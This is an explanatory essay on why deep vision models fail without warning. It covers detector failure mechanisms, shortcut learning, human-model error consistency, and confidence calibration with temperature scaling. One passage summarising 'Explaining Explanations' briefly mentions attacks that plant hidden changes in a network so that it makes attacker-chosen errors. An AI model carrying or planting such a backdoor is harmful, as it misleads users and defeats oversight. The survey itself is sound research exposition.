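# Why deep vision models fail without warning, and how their errors might be foreseen

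## The argument that opaque vision models fail without warning

A computer vision model takes a photograph or a frame of video and returns information about it, such as a label, a set of boxes or an answer to a question. Most current vision models are deep neural networks, programs that pass an image through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called parameters, until the outputs match the correct labels on a large collection of example images, so engineers do not choose them by hand. Smithsonian Magazine dates a major leap in computer vision to 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest, by a large margin.

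Some errors by deep vision models are silent failures, meaning that no low score, alarm or other sign lets a user tell the bad output from a good one. Between 2014 and 2017, a group of researchers around Devi Parikh, then at Virginia Tech, argued that these failures occur because the models are opaque, and a person who cannot see how a model produces its outputs cannot tell when the next one will be wrong.

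### What vision models output

An image classifier assigns a whole picture to one class from a fixed list. It typically computes a number between 0 and 1 for each class, with the numbers adding up to 1, and outputs the class with the largest number. A photograph of a tabby might yield 0.91 for "cat" and 0.06 for "fox", with the remaining 0.03 spread over the other classes. Engineers commonly use the largest number as a confidence score, although the calculation doesn't guarantee that a classifier is right 91% of the time when the score is 0.91.

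An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and gives each box a class and a score. The developer sets a cut-off, and the program discards boxes that score below it. A visual question answering (VQA) model takes a picture and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the dog asleep?", and returns an answer.

Errors look different in each kind of model. An ordinary classifier has to pick a class from its list, so it labels a picture even when the object in it is not on the list. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box and therefore no score. A VQA model answers in words, which read the same whether they are true or false. AI Weirdness (2018), a blog about the oddities of machine learning, gives a comic example from Visual Chatbot, a program that describes pictures and takes questions about them. Most of its training photographs had a subject, such as a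 bird or a person. Given a picture of a plain stick lying on dirt, it produced the caption "a bird is standing on a rock in the snow", and nothing in the wording marked this as a guess.

### Three meanings of "black box"

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal computation they cannot follow. Writers on computer vision use the term for at least three problems, and solving one does little to solve the others.

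Some vision models are opaque because companies keep the details secret. Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas, notes that this is often true of the vision systems that many cars use for driver assistance. Testers and safety authorities can then only feed in images and observe the outputs.

Some vision models are hard to understand because of their size. In *Grad-CAM*, a paper on a method for drawing heatmaps of the image regions behind a network's output, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point to networks more than 200 layers deep. Anyone who has the file can inspect any multiplication in such a network, but there are far too many for a person to follow.

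The last condition is that the model lacks parts a person can name. An older vision program might find the lines in a photograph, group them by direction and work out the camera's angle from the groups, and a person can describe each stage plainly. In a deep network trained as a single piece, the numbers passing from one layer to the next need not correspond to anything people have a word for. This is the sense that matters most to Selvaraju and colleagues. One of the networks in their experiments, VGG-16, came from a public library of trained models, so they were not complaining about secrecy.

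### From 2014 to 2017

The complaint about missing warnings began as a practical one. In April 2014 a Virginia Tech news article, *Engineering's Devi Parikh seeks to lessen failures in computerized visual recognition programs*, described a $150,000 award from the US Army Research Office for a project that Parikh's curriculum vitae lists as "Semantic Characterization of Failures and Beliefs of Machine Perception Systems". The article compares a faulty vision program to a sick small child who can't describe what is wrong. In one of its examples, a police officer using face recognition may not know why it is failing, or even that it is failing, and has to guess whether the light is too harsh or the face is at an odd angle. In another, a program used to search for photographs of bears has learned from pictures of a grizzly beside a lake. It can come to associate the water with the bear and miss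 polar bears altogether.

*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) distinguished two faults that researchers had tended to treat as one. Vision systems fail often, and they fail "abruptly without warning or explanation". The field had put nearly all its effort into making failures rarer. Zhang and colleagues considered the lack of warning arguably just as serious, because a vision system's output usually feeds directly into another system. A robot's route planner, for instance, may use a map of which pixels are grass and which are asphalt. If warned that the map was likely to be wrong, the robot could skip that frame and wait for a better one instead of planning a route from it. Zhang and colleagues proposed ALERT, a separate program that estimates from the input image alone whether the vision system will fail on it.

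In *Towards Transparent Systems*, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014) attributed the seemingly inexplicable failures of vision systems partly to the systems' complexity. They proposed a modest form of transparency, in which each system would come with a specification sheet briefly describing, in ordinary words, when it tends to fail.

Hardly anything in these two papers concerns deep networks. The celebrity recogniser that Bansal and colleagues examined was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and it worked from scores for nameable attributes such as hair colour or a pointy nose. One of the systems in the ALERT experiments estimated vanishing points, where the parallel edges of a room appear to meet in a picture. It detected lines and sorted them into three directions without any training, and a patient person could have followed each stage. The complaint about failure without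 warning first arose over systems that were fairly easy to interpret by later standards. This counts against the idea that the opacity of deep networks created the problem, though deep networks may have made it worse.

Selvaraju and colleagues made the firm causal claim in the 2016 paper Grad-CAM. They argued that deep networks are hard to interpret because they cannot be broken down into "intuitive and understandable" components, and that they consequently fail without warning or explanation, leaving the user wondering why. They added that hand-designed pipelines are thought to be easier to interpret, and that the field had given up those readable modules in exchange for performance. While a system is much weaker than people, as VQA models then were, they said explanations help researchers find its failure modes, the describable kinds of input on which it errs more often than usual. Once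 it is about as good as people, explanations help users place the right amount of trust in it.

That argument depends heavily on the word "consequently". If nobody can interpret a network, its failures will come without an explanation. Whether they come without a warning is a separate question, because an opaque system can have a warning signal and a transparent one can lack it. Selvaraju and colleagues offered the link as motivation in their opening paragraph. Their human studies addressed other questions, such as whether untrained people could use heatmaps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, which is a different skill from foreseeing a particular error.

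A later talk at Microsoft Research, *Explaining Decisions from Vision Models and Correcting them via Human Feedback*, by Kamar and Selvaraju, presents the argument in almost the same sentences. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview from outside this group of researchers, draws a similar connection. It describes attacks that plant hidden changes in a deep network so that it makes errors the attacker has chosen, calls susceptibility to unintuitive errors a pervasive problem, and gives the potential for such behaviour as a reason to want explanations.

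Peng Zhang's doctoral dissertation of December 2017, *Towards Interpretable Vision Systems*, makes the argument most plainly. Zhang was the first author of the ALERT paper, and Parikh chaired his dissertation committee. Zhang (2017) observes that most AI systems work as black boxes and keep users away from their inner modules. As a result, he argues, users have no idea when the system will fail, so it can fail abruptly, and they cannot find the weak part and improve it.

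Zhang illustrates the first consequence with an example from object detection. In the abstract for general readers, he writes that users do not know when the system will miss the cat in a picture of a cat, or when it will mistake a dog for a cat. The example is hypothetical, with no named detector, test images or error count, so it shows only the kind of failure he had in mind. The two errors look different to the user. When the detector mistakes a dog for a cat, the user sees a box labeled "cat" and a score, which might be low enough to arouse suspicion. When it misses a cat, the user sees no box, which is also the correct output for a picture with no cat in it.

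Zhang's remedies only partly match his diagnosis. One was a failure predictor that filters incoming images. Another was a "portfolio" system, which predicts which of several candidate vision systems will do best on a given image. Both use only the image, not the inner modules of the systems whose failures they predict. Only the rest of the dissertation exposes a model's inner workings, with models for matching words by meaning and for VQA. In the VQA models, Zhang used attention, a record of which image regions the model weighted most, as an intermediate output that people can check. The filter helped even though it leaves the inner modules inaccessible, so lack of access to them is not the whole reason why users cannot foresee failure.

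### The argument in steps

None of these authors set the reasoning out formally. Put together from their texts, it runs as follows.

1. The model makes errors.
2. The errors do not fall where people would expect them.
3. The output carries no sign that it is wrong.
4. The user cannot inspect the computation that produced the output.
5. Therefore the user cannot anticipate the model's failures.

Nobody in this literature disputes that the models make errors. The claim would be false for a model that was right on every image it processed in use, but Zhang and colleagues doubted that such a model could exist, because many vision problems are inherently ambiguous. In a narrow setting, such as a factory where a camera photographs the same part under the same lamp all day, errors might become so rare that foreseeing them would hardly matter.

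The premise that errors fall in unexpected places is less clear, and it would be false if models failed mainly on images that people also find hard. Some errors are surprising. Smithsonian Magazine recounts how a student group at MIT in 2017 added noise too faint to see to a picture of a cat, and a network then labelled it guacamole. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, says such errors surprise people because they expect a classifier to have the same nature as human intelligence. But the 2014 papers also contain plenty of errors that are easy to guess. The images that ALERT flagged for the ground robot had strong shadows or bad exposure, and the celebrity recogniser did badly in harsh light and on faces turned away from the camera. It also did badly on young women with bangs, which few people would guess. The premise therefore holds for some of a model's errors, but their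 share has to be measured.

The claim that a vision model's output carries no sign of error would be false if its confidence scores dropped when it was wrong. Strictly speaking, the claim was already false of several systems in the paper that made it famous. Zhang and colleagues compared ALERT with the vision systems' own signals, such as how evenly a segmentation program spread its probabilities over the possible labels of a pixel, or how many of the detected lines fitted none of the estimated vanishing points. These built-in signals often predicted failure better than ALERT did. ALERT did better on most of the datasets where classifiers for visual attributes faced categories absent from their training, so the built-in signals were weakest on new material. Zhang and colleagues also gave a reason to distrust such scores in general. Training rewards a classifier for correct labels but usually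 does nothing to make its confidence match its chance of being right, and classifiers tend to be overconfident.

People do have something like this signal. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes someone who glimpses a red shape and a blue one and then has to name the colour of the square. The person will probably mix up the colours, but will probably also notice the confusion and ask for another look. Users seem to want the equivalent from machines. In the interviews behind *More Than Accuracy* (2020), people with a background in machine learning preferred displays that included the probability of each prediction. The premise depends on whether that probability falls when the prediction is likely to be wrong.

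The evidence needed to refute the claim that a model's computation cannot be inspected depends on what "black box" means. If it means that the code and parameters are secret, a company can make the claim false by publishing them. If it means that the network has no parts we can name, researchers have to find such parts, and they have made progress. *Interpretable representation learning for visual intelligence*, Zhou's MIT thesis, identified individual units in visual recognition networks that detect recognisable concepts. Naming some units is still far from letting a user trace one output back through the network, and even further from letting a driver do so before the car acts. A researcher with a week to spare may therefore be able to inspect a computation that the person who depends on the result cannot.

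The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are granted. The premises rule out foreseeing an error by guessing from what would confuse a person, reading the output, or reading the computation, but they do not rule out using the model's track record. Someone can run the model on thousands of images with known answers, note where it fails and look for a pattern, all without understanding how the model works internally. ALERT and the specification sheets both work this way. The argument is valid only with the added premise that no usable record exists or that the failures in it have no pattern. Bansal and colleagues thought that vision systems often fail in patterns, for reasons such as poor image quality, too few training pictures of some group, or classes that look much alike. They conceded that some mistakes are arbitrary and set those aside. The argument is strongest for these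 arbitrary mistakes, since a record of past errors gives little help in foreseeing them.

### What "anticipation" can mean

Anticipation is a user's ability to tell, before relying on an output, that it is likely to be wrong. Participants in this debate have had at least three different abilities in mind.

One kind of warning is failure prediction, which means estimating whether a system's output will be wrong for a single input. Zhang and colleagues wanted an alarm that would signal when a vision system could not make a reliable decision about an image. A user can act on such an alarm without understanding the model. In their example of an image search for shiny black high-heeled shoes, the program can hold back pictures on which its "high-heel" classifier is unreliable, without involving the shopper. They designed the alarm for images that are familiar but difficult, and did not address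 images that differ in kind from the training data.

A general description of a system's weak spots helps people earlier, when they are choosing the system or learning to use it. Bansal and colleagues imagined a fan of Indian films who passes over a celebrity-recognition app because its specification sheet lists Indian faces as a weakness. Users can learn from other entries on such a sheet what to change, for example to find better light or photograph the face from the front. They still can't be sure whether the system will fail on a particular image, because it may recognize a badly lit face or make one of its arbitrary mistakes on a well-lit one.

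The remaining ability depends on the user's mental picture of the model, which people build from experience, explanations or assumption. Researchers can test this picture by asking people to predict the model's output on new images. How well people can do this is called the model's simulatability. Mueller's account suggests that the picture starts out wrong because people first assume that the model sees as they do. He offers explainable AI as one of three design strategies for addressing this mismatch.

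Zhang's detector illustrates the difference between an alarm, a description of the system's errors, and a user's own sense of when it will fail. An alarm would flag a particular photograph of a dog before anyone saw the label "cat". A description of the detector's errors might be that it confuses small long-haired dogs with cats in dim rooms. A user with a good mental picture of the detector would hesitate over a photograph of a Pomeranian on a dark sofa, without needing a flag or a written description. Zhang's complaint that users "have no idea" when the system will fail covers all three, but his failure predictor supplies only the alarm. A user who heeds it every day for a year may still know no more about the detector than at the start.

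## How vision models make errors that people do not expect

Zhang's two examples, the missed cat and the dog labelled as a cat, describe errors as a user sees them. Either error can arise at several points inside an object detector, some of which have little to do with what a person would find hard about the picture. Many detectors have distinct stages, so researchers can record each stage's output and find where the detector lost the animal.

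### From a photograph to a set of boxes

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps that most detectors of two common designs follow when processing an image.

A network called the backbone converts the pixels into feature maps, grids of numbers that summarise the visual patterns in each part of the picture. The backbone does not locate or name anything itself. Engineers usually take it from a successful image classifier.

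To find candidate boxes, the detector then lays a dense grid of template boxes, called anchors, in many sizes and shapes over the feature maps. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN uses a small network to give each anchor an "objectness" score for how likely it is to contain an object of any kind. Only the anchors with the highest scores go forward. A one-stage detector such as RetinaNet skips this filter and treats every anchor as a candidate. For a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN produces 1,000 candidates, while RetinaNet produces 163,206.

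Two more small networks process each candidate. A regressor shifts the edges of the box to fit the object more tightly. A classifier computes a score for every class on the developer's list, and one for "background", which covers everything else. The box around the cat might get 0.70 for "cat", 0.10 for "dog" and 0.15 for "background". If no listed class scores above a threshold, which Miller and colleagues set at 0.3, the detector drops the box.

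Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same cat, so a final step removes duplicates. The program keeps the "cat" box with the highest score, deletes any other "cat" box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and the program usually deletes a box if its IoU with the kept box is above 0.5.

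Benchmarks grade detectors with the same measure. A cat counts as found only if the detector outputs a box labeled "cat" whose IoU with a human annotator's box is above 0.5. Otherwise the cat is a false negative, whether the detector drew no box, put the box in the wrong place, or labeled its only box "dog".

### Where the cat drops out

Miller and colleagues traced each false negative to the component that caused it and found five mechanisms. They tested Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. The last two columns show how each detector's misses divide among the mechanisms.

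| Mechanism | What happens to the cat | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | No candidate box fits it | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regressor | A candidate fits, but the adjustment moves it off the cat | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Interclass classification | The box fits, but only a wrong class, such as "dog", passes the threshold | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Background classification | The box fits, but no listed class passes the threshold | 58.2% | 77.9% |
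| Classifier calibration | A correct box exists, but the last step deletes it | 7.1% | 6.6% |

In an invented example of the last mechanism, one "cat" box covers the front 70% of the animal with a score of 0.6, and another covers only the front 45% with a score of 0.8. Their IoU is about 0.64, so the program treats them as duplicates and deletes the one with the lower score. The remaining box has an IoU of only 0.45 with the cat, so the benchmark records a miss. A user would still see a box marked "cat" on the front of the cat, so a user would not notice or mind some of the misses in these figures.

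Background classification is the most common mechanism and gives the least warning. The detector places a box well around the object, then discards it because the classifier's scores are too low. The error is silent partly because the program doesn't print discarded boxes, so a cat that scores 0.29 is missing from the output just like one that scores 0.01. In Faster R-CNN, the network that scores objectness had reliably picked out the object in all of these cases, and Miller and colleagues suggest that a warning system could use that signal.

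A detector's output can also mislead a user about the cause of an error. TIDE, an earlier tool that sorts errors using only that output, puts about 40% of misses in categories that involve a badly placed box. But the regressor, the part of the detector that positions boxes, causes at most 2.5% of misses. Most of the misplaced boxes trace back to the classifier, through steps like the deletion in the example above.

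The mix of mechanisms behind missed objects also changes with the setting. On pictures taken by a humanoid robot while a person turned books, bottles and cups to odd angles in front of it, Faster R-CNN missed 37.5% of objects and RetinaNet 48.5%. Confusion between classes became the main cause, and its share of misses was 44 to 55 percentage points higher than on COCO. Miller and colleagues infer that the training pictures contained too few views from such angles. On pictures from robots exploring underground, background classification accounted for 83% to 95% of misses. Someone who knew only how a detector fails on web photographs would therefore expect the wrong kinds of error underground. Both detectors are older designs, and Miller and colleagues leave detectors based on transformers, a newer kind of network, to future work.

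### Backgrounds and textures that stand in for the object

The mechanisms locate the fault, usually in the classifier, but do not explain why a classifier would give a plainly visible cat a low score. Part of the reason is that training shifts a network's parameters towards any pattern that predicts the right label, and nothing in the procedure separates the animal from its surroundings. If most cats in the training pictures lie on sofas and most dogs stand on grass, a sofa predicts "cat" nearly as well as whiskers do.

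Researchers call this shortcut learning. The network relies on a pattern that goes along with the object in the training pictures but is not part of what makes it that object. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it. They add that related problems are known in animal psychology and education, so the tendency may be common to all learning systems. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises research on vision as finding that networks tend to learn easy features when those are enough to get the labels right, so the same object can get different labels in different surroundings. For example, the bear search in the Virginia Tech article could come to associate bears with a lake.

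Shortcuts are hard to notice because test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures. If the cats in the test set also lie on sofas, the shortcut raises the test score. The errors start when the model is given a picture of a cat on a lawn.

Texture can also act as a shortcut. To separate it from shape, researchers make "cue-conflict" pictures, in which a program gives one object the surface of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, analysed how ten people and a range of networks sorted 1,280 such pictures into 16 categories. Individual people named the shape on 62% to 86% of the pictures. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so on 18% and mostly named the texture instead. A cue-conflict picture arguably has two right answers, so a texture answer is not a plain mistake. But it shows which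 cue the network depends on, and a person looking at the outline of a cat would not expect the answer "elephant".

### An elephant in the living room

The cue that changes an output can also lie far from the object. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at various places into another COCO photograph of a living room. They ran a strong version of Faster R-CNN on each resulting image. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. Its output for other objects also changed. In some images it missed a cup or a book that it had found in the unedited living room photograph, and in one it relabelled a chair as a couch. Some of the affected objects did not overlap with the elephant. Rosenfeld and colleagues call such changes non-local effects.

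They then chose pairs of pictures at random. When they pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs on a table, the same detector labelled one partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard elsewhere, it labelled another hot dog a teddy bear. The detector may never have seen such combinations in training, so they also copied objects to new places within the same photograph. It made errors on those pictures too, such as labelling a cow's foot close to a television a "remote".

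To find out how common the effect was, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels and compared the boxes for the original objects before and after. On a fairly loose test, in which boxes could shift a good deal without counting as changed, the detections changed at 20.6% of positions. Many of these changes occurred because the pasted object covered an original one. At positions where it covered none, the figure dropped to 4.5%, so strong effects at a distance were real but uncommon. On a much stricter test, the figure for those positions was 22.4%, which also included tiny movements of a box's edge.

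An experiment with an image of a cat suggests how such errors arise. YOLOv3, another detector, labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Rosenfeld and colleagues blanked out everything outside the cat's box, and the label stayed "zebra". When they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to "dog". The cat's own pixels stayed the same throughout. The score for a box depends on features from the whole rectangle and a wide area around it, so the surroundings affect the label.

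Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the removal of duplicates spreads the effects of a pasted object. If the object makes one box disappear, a neighbouring box that the program would have deleted as a duplicate can survive, and that box may in turn displace another. They also note that pasting leaves sharp edges that rarely occur in photographs, which may account for some of the errors. They point out that people can still recognise an object out of context, though more slowly.

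### Measuring whether models and people err on the same images

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure of how often a model's errors fall where people would also struggle, which striking examples cannot show. They call it error consistency. A person and a model label the same images, and the researcher notes for each image whether both were right, both were wrong, or only one was right. Two observers who are nearly always right will nearly always agree, whatever methods they use, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce.

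If the person is right with probability p and the model with probability q, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on this share of the images:

expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 cat and dog photographs correctly, by chance they should both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4. They would then agree on a proportion of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ would be 0. If 12 of their 20 errors fall on the same photographs, both are wrong on 12 and right on 72, so they agree on 84, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If all 20 errors coincide, κ is 1. A value below 0 means that they share fewer errors than chance would give.

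The measure records only whether each answer was right. If a person calls a blurred dog a cat and a model calls it a truck, the measure counts them as agreeing, even though only the person's error would make sense to an onlooker.

On the cue-conflict pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people but 0.068, only a little above chance, between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080 with people, so years of progress in accuracy had not made the networks' errors more like people's on these pictures. Results for line drawings were similar. On black silhouettes, however, networks with better ImageNet accuracy made errors more like people's. The networks' errors were also systematic, as networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, and the highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks of different design.

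Geirhos and colleagues also compared networks that relied on shape to different degrees. The network that went by shape least often, 20.5% of the time, had a κ of 0.066 with people, while one that went by shape 81.4% of the time had a κ of 0.195. This fits the idea that networks make unfamiliar errors because they use unfamiliar cues, but even the shape-based network agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

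Later work has mostly upheld the gap between people and machines. In their review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), Wichmann and Geirhos judged deep networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognise objects. Klein, Meven and colleagues recalculated earlier results with margins of error in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025). The gap remained, but many of the reported differences between models were too small to be reliable. On the unusual test images of *LAION-C* (2025), error consistency (κ) between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

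### Are current models' errors more like people's, or only rarer?

Most of these studies tested image classifiers. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 on vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, show that errors have become much rarer, but they have become more like people's errors only in some models and on some tasks.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that errors have become rarer. In the study, nine models, from a 2017 captioning program to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, described 200 pictures, half of them film scenes with complicated social situations. The older programs overlooked important objects, misnamed them or described things that were not there, and their descriptions of the film scenes were worse than the weakest human ones. The recent models made almost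 none of these errors.

Recent models still differed from people in one way, sometimes depending on different parts of a picture to describe it. Murlidaran and Eckstein measured how much a description depended on each part by covering a third of the picture at a time and comparing the descriptions. This difference affected the descriptions less than any of the other errors, so it rarely matters while the description is right. However, covering or altering a detail that people would ignore may change what the model reports.

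Comparing a model's errors with people's is harder when the model rarely errs, because a model that makes no errors cannot share any. If a model gets all 100 of the cat and dog photographs right and a person gets 80, they agree on 80, which is exactly what chance predicts, and κ is 0. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) calculates that, for one widely used set of distorted pictures, the highest possible κ with people is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that the limit falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. A low κ for a very accurate model may therefore reflect only how seldom the model errs. The paper also claims that a model better than people must be using features people do not use.

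Two studies from 2026 compared errors image by image. In one of them, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues sorted distorted pictures by how hard people found them, so that they could compare models at matched levels of difficulty. Vision-language models had the most human-like errors overall, but none agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. The vision-language models tested were CLIP and BLIP models, which are older than current chat systems. With low-contrast pictures, models and people often failed on the same images but chose different wrong labels.

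In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) showed 80 black silhouettes to 45 models, including recent commercial systems, and compared their answers with those of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, who averaged about 72%. Only four of those 34 were as consistent with people in their errors as people are with one another (an error consistency of 0.489). All four were commercial systems, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human level, although several of them were as accurate as those four.

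Some current models, then, do fail on much the same silhouettes as people. The finding rests on 80 pictures of one unusual kind, the kind on which older networks had already improved. CLIP, from 2021, nearly reached the human level too, so the likeness does not arise simply because models are newer or larger. The likeness also carries over poorly between tasks. Athreya and Malladi ran three further tests, in which models counted colours in a chart or picked the odd one out of three items, and the rankings of models on the four tests agreed only weakly. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), a study of chart reading, found that models' errors resembled people's far less than people's errors resembled one another's.

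Other tests look for errors that people would not expect because they find the task easy. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people found the inconsistency in 86.5% of the scenes with five to ten labels. The best model, a version of GPT-5, found it in 38.2%, and guessing would find it in 12.3%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may do better. *FREAK* (2026) asked models the same question about an ordinary picture and about a version altered to contradict common sense, as a picture of a cat with five legs would. After the switch to the altered picture, the models answered only a third to a half of the cases correctly. The probabilities they gave to the possible answers did shift, which suggests that they had detected the change, but what such pictures usually show seems to have outweighed it.

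Some apparent errors are faults in the test's labels, and a model that disagrees with the official label on a hard image may be right. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators re-examined 2,972 difficult images from ImageNet without knowing the source of each label. On about half of them, they accepted the label from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, either in place of the existing label or alongside it. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on these images rose from 34% to 55%.

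### Cues that people do not track

A model's error surprises people when its output depended on a cue they do not track. A person judging whether a detector will find a cup considers the cup, the lighting and anything blocking it, but not an elephant on the other side of the room. Someone judging whether a classifier will recognise a cat looks at its outline rather than the texture of its fur. People's sense of what is hard to see predicts a model's errors fairly well on dark or blurred pictures, which are difficult for both, but not when the model relies on upholstery, texture or learned associations.

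Error consistency is only indirect evidence of whether a model's errors surprise people, because it compares those errors with the ones people make themselves, not the ones they expect from the model. A user who knows that a detector misses cats on patterned rugs can foresee a miss even in a picture where the user easily sees the cat. A person and a model may also both mistake a dog's silhouette for a bear, and the person will then see nothing wrong with the model's answer. A model that makes the same errors as people is easier to doubt only on pictures where people feel unsure.

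Different networks agree closely with one another. If they fail on the same pictures, their errors must follow from something in the pictures, even when people cannot see it. A user could in principle learn which pictures those are, or a program could search for them.

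## The view that the model's own confidence should give the warning

People act on a 70% chance of rain without knowing how the forecaster's program models the atmosphere. They can do so because it rains on about 70% of the days given that forecast. Some researchers want the same from vision models. If the score attached to each output matches how often outputs with that score are correct, a user can know when to doubt the model without seeing inside the network. The third premise of the argument from opacity, that the output carries no sign of error, is then false.

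Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe how people would use such a score. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network has low confidence about whether something blocks the road, and a diagnosis program should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Guo and colleagues add that good scores are especially valuable for neural networks because their decisions are often hard to interpret. On this view, a network can give reliable scores even when people can't interpret its decisions.

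A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. A user who wants a warning about a particular picture needs a score that is lower on wrong answers than on right ones, but several popular methods improve only calibration.

### How a wrong answer gets a score near 1

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the largest of which serves as the confidence score. For class k with logit z_k, the formula is

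p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of classes.

Suppose a classifier with three classes processes a photograph of a Pomeranian on a sofa and produces logits of 9 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". The exponentials are about 8,103, 20 and 2.7, so softmax gives "cat" a score of 8,103 / 8,126, or 0.997. A six-point lead over "dog" is enough to give the wrong answer a score close to 1. Softmax computes the score from the logits alone, without the true label, so the score is reliable only if the logits are.

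Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so its output cannot show that a picture fits none of the classes. Logits of −1, −7 and −9 give the same 0.997, although all three are low, as they might be for such a picture.

Training pushes a network's confidence scores upwards. The usual training procedure penalises a network by −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. Once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny colour pictures in 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but the penalty on those pictures rose because its probabilities had become less realistic.

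### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers with a given confidence, the share that is right equals that confidence. To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers usually sort its answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

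Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin and n is the total. For example, a model's answers to 100 pictures might fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 48 (80%) are right. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points on average.

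Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and typically found an ECE between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9%, while the far more accurate 110-layer network had 16.5%. They concluded that modern networks, unlike those of a decade earlier, were poorly calibrated, and that greater depth, greater width and some newer training practices were associated with the problem.

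This conclusion no longer holds for deep networks in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined later families of models and found that the most recent non-convolutional ones, which do not use the sliding filters of older vision networks, were well calibrated. Size and accuracy therefore do not by themselves make a network overconfident.

A badly calibrated network's confidence is easy to correct on familiar data. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax step. An engineer chooses T by trying values on labelled pictures that the network has not trained on. With T = 3, the Pomeranian's logits become 3, 1 and 0.33, and the score for "cat" drops from 0.997 to 0.83. The largest logit stays the largest, so the labels and accuracy don't change. The search for T takes a fraction of a second. In tests by Guo and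 colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%.

Little has changed for the owner of the Pomeranian, though. The answer is still "cat", and the same division has lowered the scores of the correct answers too. A threshold of 0.9 would now stop the error, but it would also stop many correct answers that used to score 0.98. A useful warning depends on how the scores rank the answers, and temperature scaling hardly changes that ranking.

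With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how pictures rank by confidence. The confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number leaves larger gaps larger. With more classes, small changes are possible. Take one picture with logits of 4, 3 and −5, and another with 4, 2.2 and 2.2. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75, but at T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.55, so the pictures swap places. The higher temperature shifts probability from the top class to both other classes in the second picture, but almost entirely to one class in the first. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, acknowledge such swaps and cite studies in which the swaps brought small gains, but argue that the effect is inherently limited.

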